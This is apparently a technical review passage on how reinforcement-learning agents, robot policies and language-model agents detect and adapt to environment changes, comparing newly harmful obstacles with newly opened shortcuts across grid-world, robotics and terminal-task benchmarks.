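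Transformer agents can benefit from weight updates too. In *The State of Reinforcement Finetuning for Transformer-based Agents*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned agents that use a short demonstration as context, training them on 50 expert recordings of each new task. On five new Meta-World tasks, the average return was 414 before fine-tuning. Updating all the weights raised it to 441 with imitation, 469 with PPO and 553 with a method that combines imitation with value estimates. When only the demonstration in the context could change, the return stayed at 414 with every algorithm.

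Hu and colleagues reported the best version of each agent from its whole fine-tuning run, so the test episodes needed to find that version would also count towards the budget.

Both studies gave the agent recordings of an expert that had already learned the new task. If lava became harmless, such a recording could show the expert walking across it. The agent would then only have to copy the shortcut, so success with demonstrations is weak evidence that an agent could discover it in a few episodes of its own.

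## Why can an agent recover from a new obstacle yet miss a new shortcut?

An agent with no expert recording to copy can learn about a change only from the results of its own actions. If it has learned to cross harmless lava and the lava becomes lethal, it dies in the next episode. But if lethal lava becomes harmless, an agent on the safe route earns the same return as before, and nothing in the episode indicates that a better route now exists.

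### What the old route can reveal

Part of this asymmetry follows from how the adaptation gap is calculated, because a harmful shift must lower an optimal policy's average return, whereas a beneficial shift may leave it unchanged.

How much evidence the agent collects depends on how often it uses the part of the environment that changed. Let $N(s,a)$ be the number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$ over $k$ episodes. If the starting states are the same before and after the shift, the difference between the data from the old and new environments is

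$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{old data}\,\|\,\text{new data}) = \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{E}\left[N(s,a)\right]\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(s',r \mid s,a)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(s',r \mid s,a)\big)$$

where the expectation is for the old environment. Only actions whose results have changed add anything to the sum. An agent that never steps onto the lava gets the same data in both environments, so no learning algorithm could detect the difference from that data. A single step onto the lava would settle the question.

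The same asymmetry appears in bandits, decision problems without states in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) studies options whose rewards can fall but never rise. Apart from noise, an option's past average then never underestimates its future rewards, so the learner can safely ignore an option that has done badly. When rewards drop at a few moments and stay constant in between, the algorithm's regret in each constant period grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

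This is impossible if rewards can also rise, unless the learner gives up the best worst-case guarantee. Seznec and colleagues cite a theorem for two options. If a learner has regret $R$ over $T$ rounds without a change, and $T$ is large enough, then there is a problem with two changes on which its regret is at least

$$\frac{T}{22R}$$

In the proof, the worse option becomes the better one for a while, but the learner tries it too rarely to notice. Over a million rounds, a learner with a regret of 100 in the unchanging problem could lose at least 450 this way. A learner that checks the worse option less often can lose more when that option improves.

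However, Seznec and colleagues also proved that assuming that rewards never rise does not improve the worst-case growth rate of regret. The assumption does help when one option is clearly better than the others.

### Why a trained policy stops looking

Many agents explore by acting at random some of the time. In the ε-greedy method, the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Designers usually reduce $\varepsilon$ during training because random actions lower the agent's reward once it knows a good route.

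This makes unfamiliar routes extremely rare. Suppose the safe route passes ten cells that border the lava, and the agent has to turn and then move forward to step onto it. With seven actions, the probability of choosing both at random is $(\varepsilon/7)^2$ at each cell. The agent therefore touches the lava about once in 490 episodes at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and about once in 49,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. It still has to cross the lava to learn that the route is faster, and at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each further step that goes against its learned policy makes the crossing 700 times less likely.

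Balloch, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent should keep exploring even after its policy has converged. In their example, a maze gains a shortcut while the old solution still works. An agent that explores where its predictions fail may find the shortcut slowly or never, because its predictions still hold along the route it already takes.

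Another option is to start exploring again when something changes. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) tested this with MORPHIN, a version of Q-learning that resets its exploration rate when a statistical test detects a change. After the researchers added a "jump" action, MORPHIN found a better route, while ordinary Q-learning kept using its old one. But if the test monitored returns, it would not detect that lava had become harmless, because an agent that still avoided the lava would get the same returns as before.

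A bonus for neglected actions can encourage exploration without a trigger. IntroRL, a set of programs based on Sutton and Barto's reinforcement-learning textbook, compares Dyna-Q and Dyna-Q+ on two mazes, one where the route becomes blocked and one where a shortcut opens. Dyna-Q learns a model of the maze and practises in it between real steps, but this practice can't reveal a shortcut that is missing from the model. Dyna-Q+ adds a bonus of $\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$ to the value of an action that the agent last tried $\tau$ steps ago.

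The size of the bonus strongly affects how long the agent takes to retry an action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses $\kappa = 10^{-4}$ in its simulation of the blocked maze. In the lava grid, the bonus would have to raise the value of stepping into the lava from 0 to more than 0.64. With $\kappa = 10^{-4}$, that would take about 41 million steps, or a million episodes on the safe route. With $\kappa = 0.01$, it would take only about 100 episodes, but the agent would also keep retrying every other action it had not tried recently, most of them useless.

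### Eleven exploration methods, five changes

*Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), also a chapter of Balloch's thesis, tested whether exploration methods designed for unchanging tasks help agents adapt. It compared plain PPO with ten agents that each added an exploration method to PPO.

Four of the changes took place in grid worlds, with ten random seeds per agent. The door needed a different key, lethal lava became harmless, harmless lava became lethal, or solid walls turned into lethal lava. In the fifth, with five seeds, a simulated walker's thighs grew from 0.15 to 0.3 metres. The agents trained until most runs had converged, then continued learning after an unannounced change. Some methods normally reduce exploration gradually, but the researchers switched this off. They note that most or all of the agents might otherwise have ignored the harmless lava.

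The table gives results for the runs that learned the original task. The transfer score, or transfer area under the curve, is the average of the final return before the change and the mean return while adapting. Adaptation times include only runs that also converged after the change.

| Agent | What it adds to PPO | Changed key: million steps to adapt | Harmless lava: transfer score | Lethal lava: transfer score | Lethal lava: runs that recovered |
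|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nothing | 1.50 | 0.966 | 0.743 | 60% |
| NoisyNets | Random noise in the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.769 | 0.837 | 80% |
| DIAYN | A bonus for skills that a second network can tell apart | 1.52 | 0.970 | 0.625 | 30% |
| RE3 | A bonus for visiting a wide spread of states | 1.21 | 0.937 | 0.682 | 20% |
| RISE | A similar bonus, calculated within each episode | 1.41 | 0.942 | 0.707 | 30% |
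| REVD | A bonus for visiting different states from the last episode | 1.27 | 0.969 | 0.730 | 50% |
| RND | A bonus for observations unlike those seen before | 1.23 | 0.937 | 0.625 | 30% |
| NGU | A bonus for states new to the episode and to the whole run | 1.58 | 0.948 | 0.686 | 40% |
| RIDE | A bonus for actions that change the scene a lot | 1.53 | 0.950 | 0.763 | 60% |
| ICM | A bonus for surprising results of the agent's own actions | 1.57 | 0.922 | 0.543 | 30% |
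| GIRL | A bonus for states that a generative model reconstructs badly | 1.57 | 0.955 | 0.601 | 20% |

When the lava became harmless, DIAYN, RE3 and RIDE did well, but NGU, GIRL, ICM and NoisyNets did not reliably find the shortcut. The researchers conclude that explicit diversity, meaning a reward for varied experience, matters even more for shortcuts than for other changes. DIAYN rewards the agent when each of its skills leads to recognisably different states, and harmless lava adds new states for those skills to reach. NoisyNets varies the agent's actions but does not reward it for returning to something new.

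The researchers suggest that ICM adapts poorly because it ignores changes that the agent did not cause. This explanation is less convincing for lava, since surviving a step onto it results from the agent's own action. A simpler possibility is that ICM gives its bonus only after the agent encounters something unexpected, and the trained policy rarely goes near the lava.

The transfer scores are weak evidence for any of this. In another of Balloch's experiments, which probably used the same eight-by-eight lava maze, the safe route earned 0.972 and the shortcut 0.991. If so, an agent that never left the safe route would score 0.972 on transfer, higher than every score in the harmless-lava column, and one that switched immediately would score about 0.982. The column mostly reflects how well the agents kept their old performance, and the evidence that DIAYN found the shortcut comes from its learning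 curve. NoisyNets' low score also seems to reflect more than a missed shortcut, since two of the seven runs that had learned the original maze did not converge again after the change.

These returns also help explain the six-way tie at 20,500 steps, since the old route already earned 98% of the new maximum. That step count is also about two PPO training batches, each with 2,048 steps from each of five parallel copies of the environment.

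Plain PPO's results weaken the case for special exploration methods. Its transfer score was only 0.004 below DIAYN's, and it found the shortcut in Balloch's other experiment. But plain PPO still explores, because it samples its actions from a probability distribution and gets a small bonus for keeping them varied. The categories are also too broad to support firm conclusions. NGU is also classed as a diversity method, but it did not reliably find the shortcut.

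Randomness was more useful when the old behaviour stopped working well. NoisyNets adapted to the new key in about a third fewer steps than plain PPO. After the walker's thighs grew, DIAYN and NoisyNets needed about 1.7 million steps to adapt, half as many as PPO. Balloch suggests that the best actions for the longer legs were close to the old ones, so the agent could find them through small random variations.

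### Exploration and barriers

Most runs never recovered after the lava became lethal. RE3 had the shortest average adaptation time, 896,000 steps, but that average covers only the two of its ten runs that succeeded. Plain PPO took longer on average but recovered in six runs. NoisyNets had the best record, with eight recoveries and an average of 963,000 steps.

Before the change, these agents had learned to run straight across the lava. The researchers describe the resulting weights as a poor, even adversarial, starting point for learning the long way round. The immediate loss of reward is evidence that the old route no longer works, but not of where the new one is. The agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal, even if its route is nearly correct.

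When walls turned into lava, almost every run recovered, but the exploration methods were hard to rank. Average adaptation times ranged from 414,000 steps for RE3 to 769,000 for ICM, with standard deviations between 207,000 and 469,000. NGU's standard deviation was 91% of its mean. Balloch concludes that general-purpose exploration methods are unlikely to help much with difficult barriers, where an agent can reuse little of what it knows.

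Turning walls into lava may not count as a harmful shift. The agent couldn't walk through the walls before, so the best route and its return don't change if the gaps stay in place. But mistakes are now fatal, which makes the route harder to learn. The result is therefore better evidence about difficult learning problems than about environments where the best attainable return has fallen.

### How WorldCloner detects and uses a change

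*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, the rule-based agent that adapted to a changed key faster than PPO. WorldCloner combines a neural policy trained with PPO and a set of rules that predict the result of each action.

Each rule has conditions, an action and an effect. For example, if the agent is in columns 2 to 5, facing right with nothing in front of it, then moving forward increases its column number by one. After every action during training, WorldCloner compares the result with its rules:

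- If a rule already predicts the result, the rules stay the same.
- If a rule has the right action and effect but its conditions are too narrow, WorldCloner widens them to include the current state.
- If a rule applies but predicts the wrong effect, WorldCloner splits its conditions to exclude the current state.
- If no rule fits, WorldCloner adds one for that state alone.

A single observation is enough to revise a rule, whereas a neural world model may need many examples.

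After training, WorldCloner stops learning but continues to check its predictions. It starts learning again if the same rule fails twice in a row, or if predictions from the same state fail on more than two consecutive visits. Suppose the yellow key stops opening the door. WorldCloner removes the old rule when it fails. The policy then practises in episodes simulated with the revised rules, where carrying the yellow key to the door no longer opens it. Standing at the door loses value, so the agent tries other actions and eventually picks up the blue key. When that key opens the door, WorldCloner adds a new rule, and the policy can practise the new solution in simulation too.

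The policy trains on a mixture of 60% real and 40% simulated experience. With more simulation, it did not regain its full performance.

Balloch, Peng and colleagues compared WorldCloner with PPO and DreamerV2 in an eight-by-eight maze with lava along one side. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Agent | Lava becomes harmless: return | Steps to adapt | Lava becomes lethal: return | Steps to adapt |
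|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.972 → 0.991 | 139,000 | 0.992 → 0.971 | 2.08 million |
| DreamerV2 | 0.965, never found the shortcut | – | 0.992 → 0.968 | 1.05 million |
| WorldCloner | 0.972 → 0.991 | 83,000 | 0.992 → 0.972 | 1.07 million |

The reward formula in Balloch's thesis implies that the safe route takes about 18 steps and the lava route about 6. The shortcut cuts the journey by two thirds but adds only 0.019 to the return. When the lava becomes lethal, an agent that walks into it loses 0.99, about fifty times what the shortcut adds.

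DreamerV2 did not find the shortcut in 2.5 million steps. It trains its policy only on experience that its world model simulates, and that model still predicted that lava was lethal. The policy therefore kept to the safe route and collected no data that could correct the model. Balloch compares this to a commuter whose mental map covers only the usual drive to work, so the map doesn't help when a shortcut opens.

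Lethal lava breaks this loop because the old policy walks into it and collects data that contradict the model. The corrected model then produces simulated episodes from which the policy can learn. DreamerV2 needed about half as many steps as PPO to adapt. According to a caption in the thesis, PPO failed to regain maximum performance after this change. But PPO's reported average final return was 0.971, slightly higher than DreamerV2's, so its clearer disadvantage was speed.

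PPO and WorldCloner found the shortcut because their policies still varied their actions a little. WorldCloner could not detect that the lava was harmless until the agent stepped onto it, and it has no special method for getting the agent to do so. Both agents took more than 25,000 steps to react, or roughly 1,400 episodes at 18 steps each. They responded to lethal lava and the changed key much sooner, but took far longer to learn the new solutions.

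The obstacle was therefore easier to notice than the shortcut but harder to adapt to. An agent that has lost its route across the lava must find an 18-step replacement while earning nothing. An agent looking for the shortcut only has to find a six-step route, and it still earns almost the full return from its old route while it searches.

### When is a search worth its price?

An agent that never finds a shortcut hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because looking for one can cost more than it gains. The earlier condition for testing the lava extends to any possible shortcut. If a failed test costs $c$ and a successful one gains $g$ in each of $k$ episodes, including the test itself, testing is worthwhile when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

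$$p > \frac{c}{c + gk}$$

The illustrative lava grid has $c = 0.64$ and $g = 0.27$, which gives the 19% threshold for ten episodes. In the maze that Balloch and colleagues used, a failed test loses 0.972 and the shortcut gains only 0.019 per episode.

| Episodes left | Threshold in the illustrative grid | Threshold in the WorldCloner maze |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 98% |
| 3 | 44% | 94% |
| 10 | 19% | 84% |
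| 100 | 2.3% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.24% | 4.9% |

With ten episodes left in the WorldCloner maze, an agent should usually ignore the lava shortcut, trying it only if it is already fairly sure that the lava is harmless. DreamerV2 had 2.5 million steps, enough for well over 100,000 episodes on the safe route. With that many episodes, trying the lava is worthwhile even if the chance that it is harmless is only 0.04%.

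The calculation assumes that the agent knows which place to test. Suppose instead that five places in the illustrative grid might have become a shortcut, that at most one has, and that each failed test ends the episode. An agent with ten episodes could test one place per episode until it finds a shortcut or has tested all five. It gains 0.88 on average if a shortcut exists, after subtracting the losses from failed tests, and loses 3.2 if none does. The search is worthwhile only if the probability that a shortcut exists is above 78%, compared with 19% when there is a single place to test.

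An agent has more reason to test for a shortcut when the test risks little. For example, an agent may pass a previously locked door on its way to fetch the key. Trying the door first adds one step if it is still locked and saves 15 if it is open. This is worthwhile even in a single episode if the door has more than a one in 16 chance, or about 6%, of being open. An agent could therefore check doors often while still avoiding lava.

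A failed test also becomes less informative with time. If lethal lava has a 1% chance of becoming harmless in each episode, the probability that it has done so is above 19% after 22 episodes. An agent with ten episodes left at that point should try the lava again. This is a reason to favour bonuses that grow with time, as in Dyna-Q+, although a bonus that depends only on time doesn't account for the harm a failed test would do.

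### Silent obstacles and obvious shortcuts

How easily an agent notices a change depends more on whether the change affects what the agent already does than on whether it is harmful or beneficial. Doubling the length of every step may shorten the best route, and the agent will notice the change on its first move. If a key starts to work from two cells away, the agent may not notice if it always walks right up to the key. A new hazard in a room the agent never enters is just as hard to notice as harmless lava. The hazard doesn't affect an optimal policy that stays out of the room, but it could kill an agent that later explores it.

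Rewards along the way can also reveal a change before the agent reaches its goal. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) adds a second landing pad to a simulated moon-landing task and switches the target between the two pads. The agent can't see which pad is the target, but the rewards during its descent depend on the target's position, so it gets evidence of a switch fairly quickly. In MiniGrid, the agent gets no such evidence because the only reward comes at the end. A new bonus on a familiar route would also show up in the agent's rewards at once.

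Obstacles may still require a lot of exploration after the agent notices them. *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turned a one-room grid into a two-room grid after 25,000 episodes, blocking several of the best routes. Averaged over ten runs, every method earned low rewards for about 5,000 episodes before recovering. The methods included exploration bonuses for actions the agent had rarely tried, so the recovery doesn't show that failure alone is enough for an agent to find a new route.

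The direct comparison between harmless and newly lethal lava used small mazes and three to ten runs per agent. A larger environment would have more places to search, which could make a shortcut much harder to find by chance. But it could also contain clues that these mazes lack, such as another agent walking safely across the lava.

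## Do language-model agents and robot policies notice and use changes?

An agent built on a large language model can learn about a change from more than its reward. If a command fails, the agent can read the error message, inspect the settings and try something else within the same episode. It also starts with much broader training than a policy from a small simulator, such as the door-and-key agent, which has encountered keys and doors only in its grid. The language model has learned from an enormous range of text how files, programs and online shops usually work. This knowledge helps the agent interpret unfamiliar results, but it also leads the agent to make assumptions that may no longer be true.

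A language model's input is a growing transcript of its actions and their results, so it can adapt in context without weight updates. Many robot policies receive only the latest camera images and a written instruction, so they adapt only if developers update their weights. Developers can train either kind of system further on demonstrations or rewards.

### Robot policies with fixed weights

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds 22 kinds of change that are present from the start of an episode and 20 that occur partway through. For example, an object may start in an unfamiliar place or move while the robot is reaching for it. Other changes affect the cameras, the robot's starting position, the execution of its commands or the wording of the instruction. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks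 without training them further. The table gives success rates for six of the policies.

| Policy | No change | Change from the start | Change mid-episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| RIPT-VLA | 87.9% | 54.8% | 60.1% |

Across all 17 policies, success fell by an average of 32.1 points when the change was there from the start and 26.5 points when it came mid-episode. RIPT-VLA, whose developers had trained it further through interaction, lost about as much as the average policy.

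Much of the loss was avoidable. The researchers checked whether a robot could still complete each altered task and removed the tasks it could not. Under one change to how the robot executed commands, 15 of the policies succeeded in at most 5% of episodes, but X-VLA succeeded in 72% and LingBot-VA in 87%.

Success could be lower or higher when a change came mid-episode rather than at the start. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of episodes when the target location for an object was changed at the start, but in only 29% when it moved mid-episode. With altered cameras, it succeeded in 6% of episodes when the change came at the start and 61% when it came mid-episode, perhaps because it had already done part of the task by then.

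Some policies barely responded to changes. In preliminary tests, they made the same grasping movement after the researchers removed the target object, and they followed almost the same path when meaningless text replaced the instruction. The researchers also compared normal runs with runs in which the camera image froze just before a change. When the target object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of episodes with live images and in none with frozen ones. Without a change, live images raised its success rate by 51.5 percentage points. The policy therefore relies heavily on live images in familiar conditions, but it could hardly use them to find an object that had moved.

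Pausing after a change raised the average success rate of four out of five policies by 19 to 28 points, possibly because some of the disturbances were temporary. It lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 16 points. Like other success rates, these scores would not show whether a policy had missed a shortcut.

### Language-model agents and a hidden rule

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) requires language-model agents to discover a rule and then notice that it has changed. One task is to supervise production in a factory. For each work order, the agent sees eight numbers, such as the labour hours remaining and the trend in the line's output, and chooses one of four actions, from keeping the current schedule to moving the work elsewhere.

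Only three of the eight numbers matter. A hidden rule turns them into a score between −1 and 1, and a higher score calls for a stronger action. The rule may add the three numbers, require all of them to pass a threshold, require any one to pass, or check them in order of priority. The agent knows the four possible rules but not which one applies.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases and see what each of the four actions would earn in them. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, the rule changes without warning. A new number replaces one of the three that mattered, and another of the three begins to count in the opposite direction. The agent still sees how much its choices earn, but past cases disappear from its transcript, so it must work out the new rule mainly from its own test cases.

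Wang and colleagues rescale the reward in each case so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1. If $\bar p$ is the agent's average and $\bar b$ is the average for random choices, the calibrated accuracy is

$$\text{CA} = \frac{\bar p - \bar b}{1 - \bar b}$$

The researchers know the hidden rule, so they can compute the best action exactly. Perfect choices always score 100%, and an agent's distance from 100% is its adaptation gap, rescaled.

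To measure recognition, they ask the agent which numbers matter, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end. Every change has three parts: one number drops out, one comes in and one reverses. The recognition score for an episode is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of parts that the agent reports correctly, $FP$ the number it reports wrongly and $FN$ the number it misses. An agent that reports the replacement but misses the reversal scores 4/5, or 80%.

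The table covers eight models and 256 episodes, with tasks from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

| Model | Calibrated accuracy | Test cases per episode | Change recognition | Identical reports before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | 88 | 63.7% | 12.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 99 | 47.6% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 113 | 44.5% | 29.4% |
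| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 42 | 25.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 23 | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 13 | 10.3% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 8 | 13.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 5 | 6.3% | 33.3% |

Agents gave identical reports before and after the change in 36.3% of the 2,037 episodes with two complete reports. A different report is weak evidence that an agent recognised the change. For example, Llama 3.1 8B changed its report in two thirds of its episodes but scored only 6.3% for recognition.

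Agents more often noticed that a different number now mattered than that a familiar number's effect had reversed. In one factory episode, GPT-6 Sol collected two test cases that differed only in the output trend. They indicated that a rising trend now required stronger action, the opposite of the old rule. The agent correctly identified the number that had begun to matter but still applied the old rule to the trend. On one work order with falling output, it chose the strongest action and earned −0.33, when a mild one would have earned 0.5.

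For the six models that had learned something about the original rule, accuracy fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the change. It partly recovered but was still 7 to 19 points below its earlier level in the last two batches.

Three further experiments on seven of the models help explain the low scores. Leaving the rule unchanged raised accuracy by an average of 5.3 points. Keeping past cases in the transcript raised it by 10.3 points, even though the rule still changed. Requiring the agents to run more test cases made no significant difference. Wang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the tests directly, but they conclude that agents choose uninformative ones, which fits these results.

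### Terminal tasks whose old solution stops working

A terminal agent operates a computer by typing commands. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the computer so that a solution that had worked would fail. The agent got the same instructions and had to pass the same tests, but nobody told it about the change.

GPT-5.5 helps to build these tasks in several steps:

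1. It attempts the original task eight times, and the task stays in the set if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It lists what the successful attempts took for granted, such as a writable folder or a particular version of a tool.
3. It designs a change that breaks one of these assumptions and writes a solution that works around it.
4. The system keeps the change only if the new solution passes the tests and the original solution fails.
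5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve adapting to the change, and no attempt may cheat.

Singh and colleagues made 345 pairs of original and changed tasks from three existing collections. Seven models attempted each task five times, starting afresh each time, so they had to notice and work around the change within a single episode. The table lists success rates on the original tasks, then on the changed ones.

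| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% → 74.5% | 93.2% → 71.7% | 88.8% → 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% → 61.9% | 65.0% → 39.5% | 75.9% → 46.6% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 92.7% → 74.7% | 83.6% → 58.3% | 73.8% → 61.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.4% → 74.2% | 70.2% → 49.3% | 66.0% → 54.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% → 29.4% | 52.7% → 17.6% | 28.0% → 13.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71.9% → 35.5% | 48.3% → 16.6% | 40.0% → 16.6% |
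| Mistral Large 3 | 64.5% → 23.6% | 32.4% → 10.3% | 21.1% → 6.9% |

Singh and colleagues call the drop between the two scores the "adaptation gap", a term this report uses differently. Their measure can make weak models look better than they are. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral Large 3 dropped by 14 points, about half as much as GPT-5.4-mini, but it solved only 6.9% of the changed tasks. Every changed task has a working solution, so the best attainable success rate is 100%. Mistral fell 93 points short of that, compared with 53 for GPT-5.4-mini.

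Some changes produced an error message, while others caused silent failures. In one task, the agent had to count the errors and warnings in a set of log files. The researchers stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. GPT-5.4-mini checked this result by inspecting the raw bytes, then decoded the files before counting. In one run, GPT-5.5 repeated the search and reported counts of zero.

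Telling the agents exactly what had changed recovered an average of 72% of the loss on Endless Terminals, so finding and diagnosing the change was a large part of the difficulty. Noticing the change was not enough, however. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both recognised it in about 80% of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 78% of attempts and Grok in only 47%. GPT-5.5 also judged whether the agents had recognised the change and revised their approach, which could bias the comparison.

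More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5% of the changed Endless Terminals tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high effort. Kimi 2.6 did best at medium effort.

### Do these benchmarks include easier tasks?

Neither benchmark includes changes designed to make a task easier. In AdaExploreBench, the reward for the best action ranges from about 0.32 to 0.98, depending on how clearly the hidden score favours one action. A new rule can therefore slightly raise or lower the best total by chance, but calibrated accuracy removes this difference by rescaling every case to the same maximum.

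The terminal benchmark excludes ordinary shortcuts by design, because it includes a change only if the original solution fails, and a shortcut leaves that solution working. A change that removed the old method and also introduced an easier one could qualify, but the pass-or-fail score would not record the time saved.

Both benchmarks therefore concentrate on changes that disrupt old behaviour, which are the easiest for an agent to notice. The failures they record don't show how often language-model agents miss a better method while the old one still works. AdaExploreBench would be a good place to measure this, since an agent could look for improvements using test cases that don't reduce its reward.

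### Robots that get corrections from a language model

A language model can also watch a robot and correct it. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) paired a robot policy with Claude Opus 5.5 and added a constant error to every motion command. At regular intervals, Claude compared the commanded movements with the actual ones and wrote corrections such as "push right, slightly".

Robot policies don't normally understand such corrections. Adding them to the instructions of an untrained policy lowered its success under a random drift from 42% to 16%. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the part of the policy that produces movements, using 840 practice episodes. If the policy planned movement $a$ and Claude estimated the drift as $\hat\delta$, the training target was

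$$a' = a - \hat\delta$$

They also paired the same situations with different corrections and the movements that matched them, so that the policy had to use the text to choose the right movement. During the tests, the policy's weights stayed fixed and only Claude's corrections changed.

| Test condition | Success without Claude | Success with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| The same drift in every episode | 0.09 | 0.87 |
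| Drift that reverses during the episode | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| A random drift in each episode | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Random drift in altered scenes (LIBERO-Plus) | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Random drift and an event in the scene (LIBERO-MAX) | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The policy could follow the reversed drift because the same kind of correction still applied in the opposite direction. The researchers helped Claude notice the reversal by adding a sentence to its prompt saying that the drift might change. LIBERO-MAX also changes the scene during the episode, and correcting the robot's movements is often not enough. The success rate there was five times as high with Claude as without it, but still only one in five.

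A small drift, like the steering offset in the driving tests, affects every movement, and the robot can cancel most of it. Claude sometimes reported drift when there was none, which explains the fall from 0.96 to 0.89.

Claude can handle a change of goal too. When a user asked for a different task after the robot had started, the policy completed it in only 7% of episodes, because it had never learned to do that task from the position the robot was in. Success rose to 91% when the robot first retraced its movements.

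Controlling the robot through a policy was also faster than having the language model control it directly. Under drift, the paired system took a median of 55 seconds per success. GPT-6 Astra, controlling the robot directly, succeeded about as often under random drift but took 2.1 minutes.

### Reinforcement learning in one environment, tests in another

In the results so far, the weights stayed fixed once testing began. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in one environment and then tested it in four others without further training. They used two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. The five environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). The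 table gives the larger model's scores, with the training environment in bold.

| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
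| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training the larger model in one environment raised its score there by an average of 41.5 points, but raised its scores in other environments by an average of only 3.4. The smaller model's average gain in other environments was 3.3 points. The averages for other environments include losses as well as gains. The larger model improved in 15 of the 20 tests in a new environment and got worse in five. Training on SearchQA raised its WebShop score by 18 points, apparently because it had learned to write better searches, but lowered its ALFWorld score by 10.

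The largest loss came after BabyAI training, when the WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on this list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

Training in a second environment caused little forgetting of the first. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, while its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. But training in a second environment could lower an agent's score in an environment it had never trained in. BabyAI training after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

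Training also made agents more direct. After practising easy BabyAI tasks, the smaller model averaged 4.2 turns per episode, down from 10.8. Shorter episodes save time but may give agents fewer chances to notice an improvement in the environment.

### Training on changed versions of a task

Reinforcement learning helps more with hidden changes if the training includes them. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at a task and reinforces the better ones. Training on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks raised success from 36.3% to 56.9% on unchanged test tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed ones.

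They then replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half. Success on changed test tasks rose to 29.5%, and success on unchanged ones did not fall. Success on changed tasks reached 37.9% when the model also had to label the purpose of each action, for example as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. The benefit was much smaller on TB-Lite, where success on changed tasks was 5.0% with mixed training and 2.7% with ordinary tasks alone. The same process created the changes for training and testing, so these gains may not extend to other kinds of change.

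For robots, demonstrations can serve the same purpose. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* fine-tuned π0.5 on ten demonstrations of each of eight tasks, then tested it on other tasks under five kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. About 70% of this gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With altered cameras, success reached only 20.8%.

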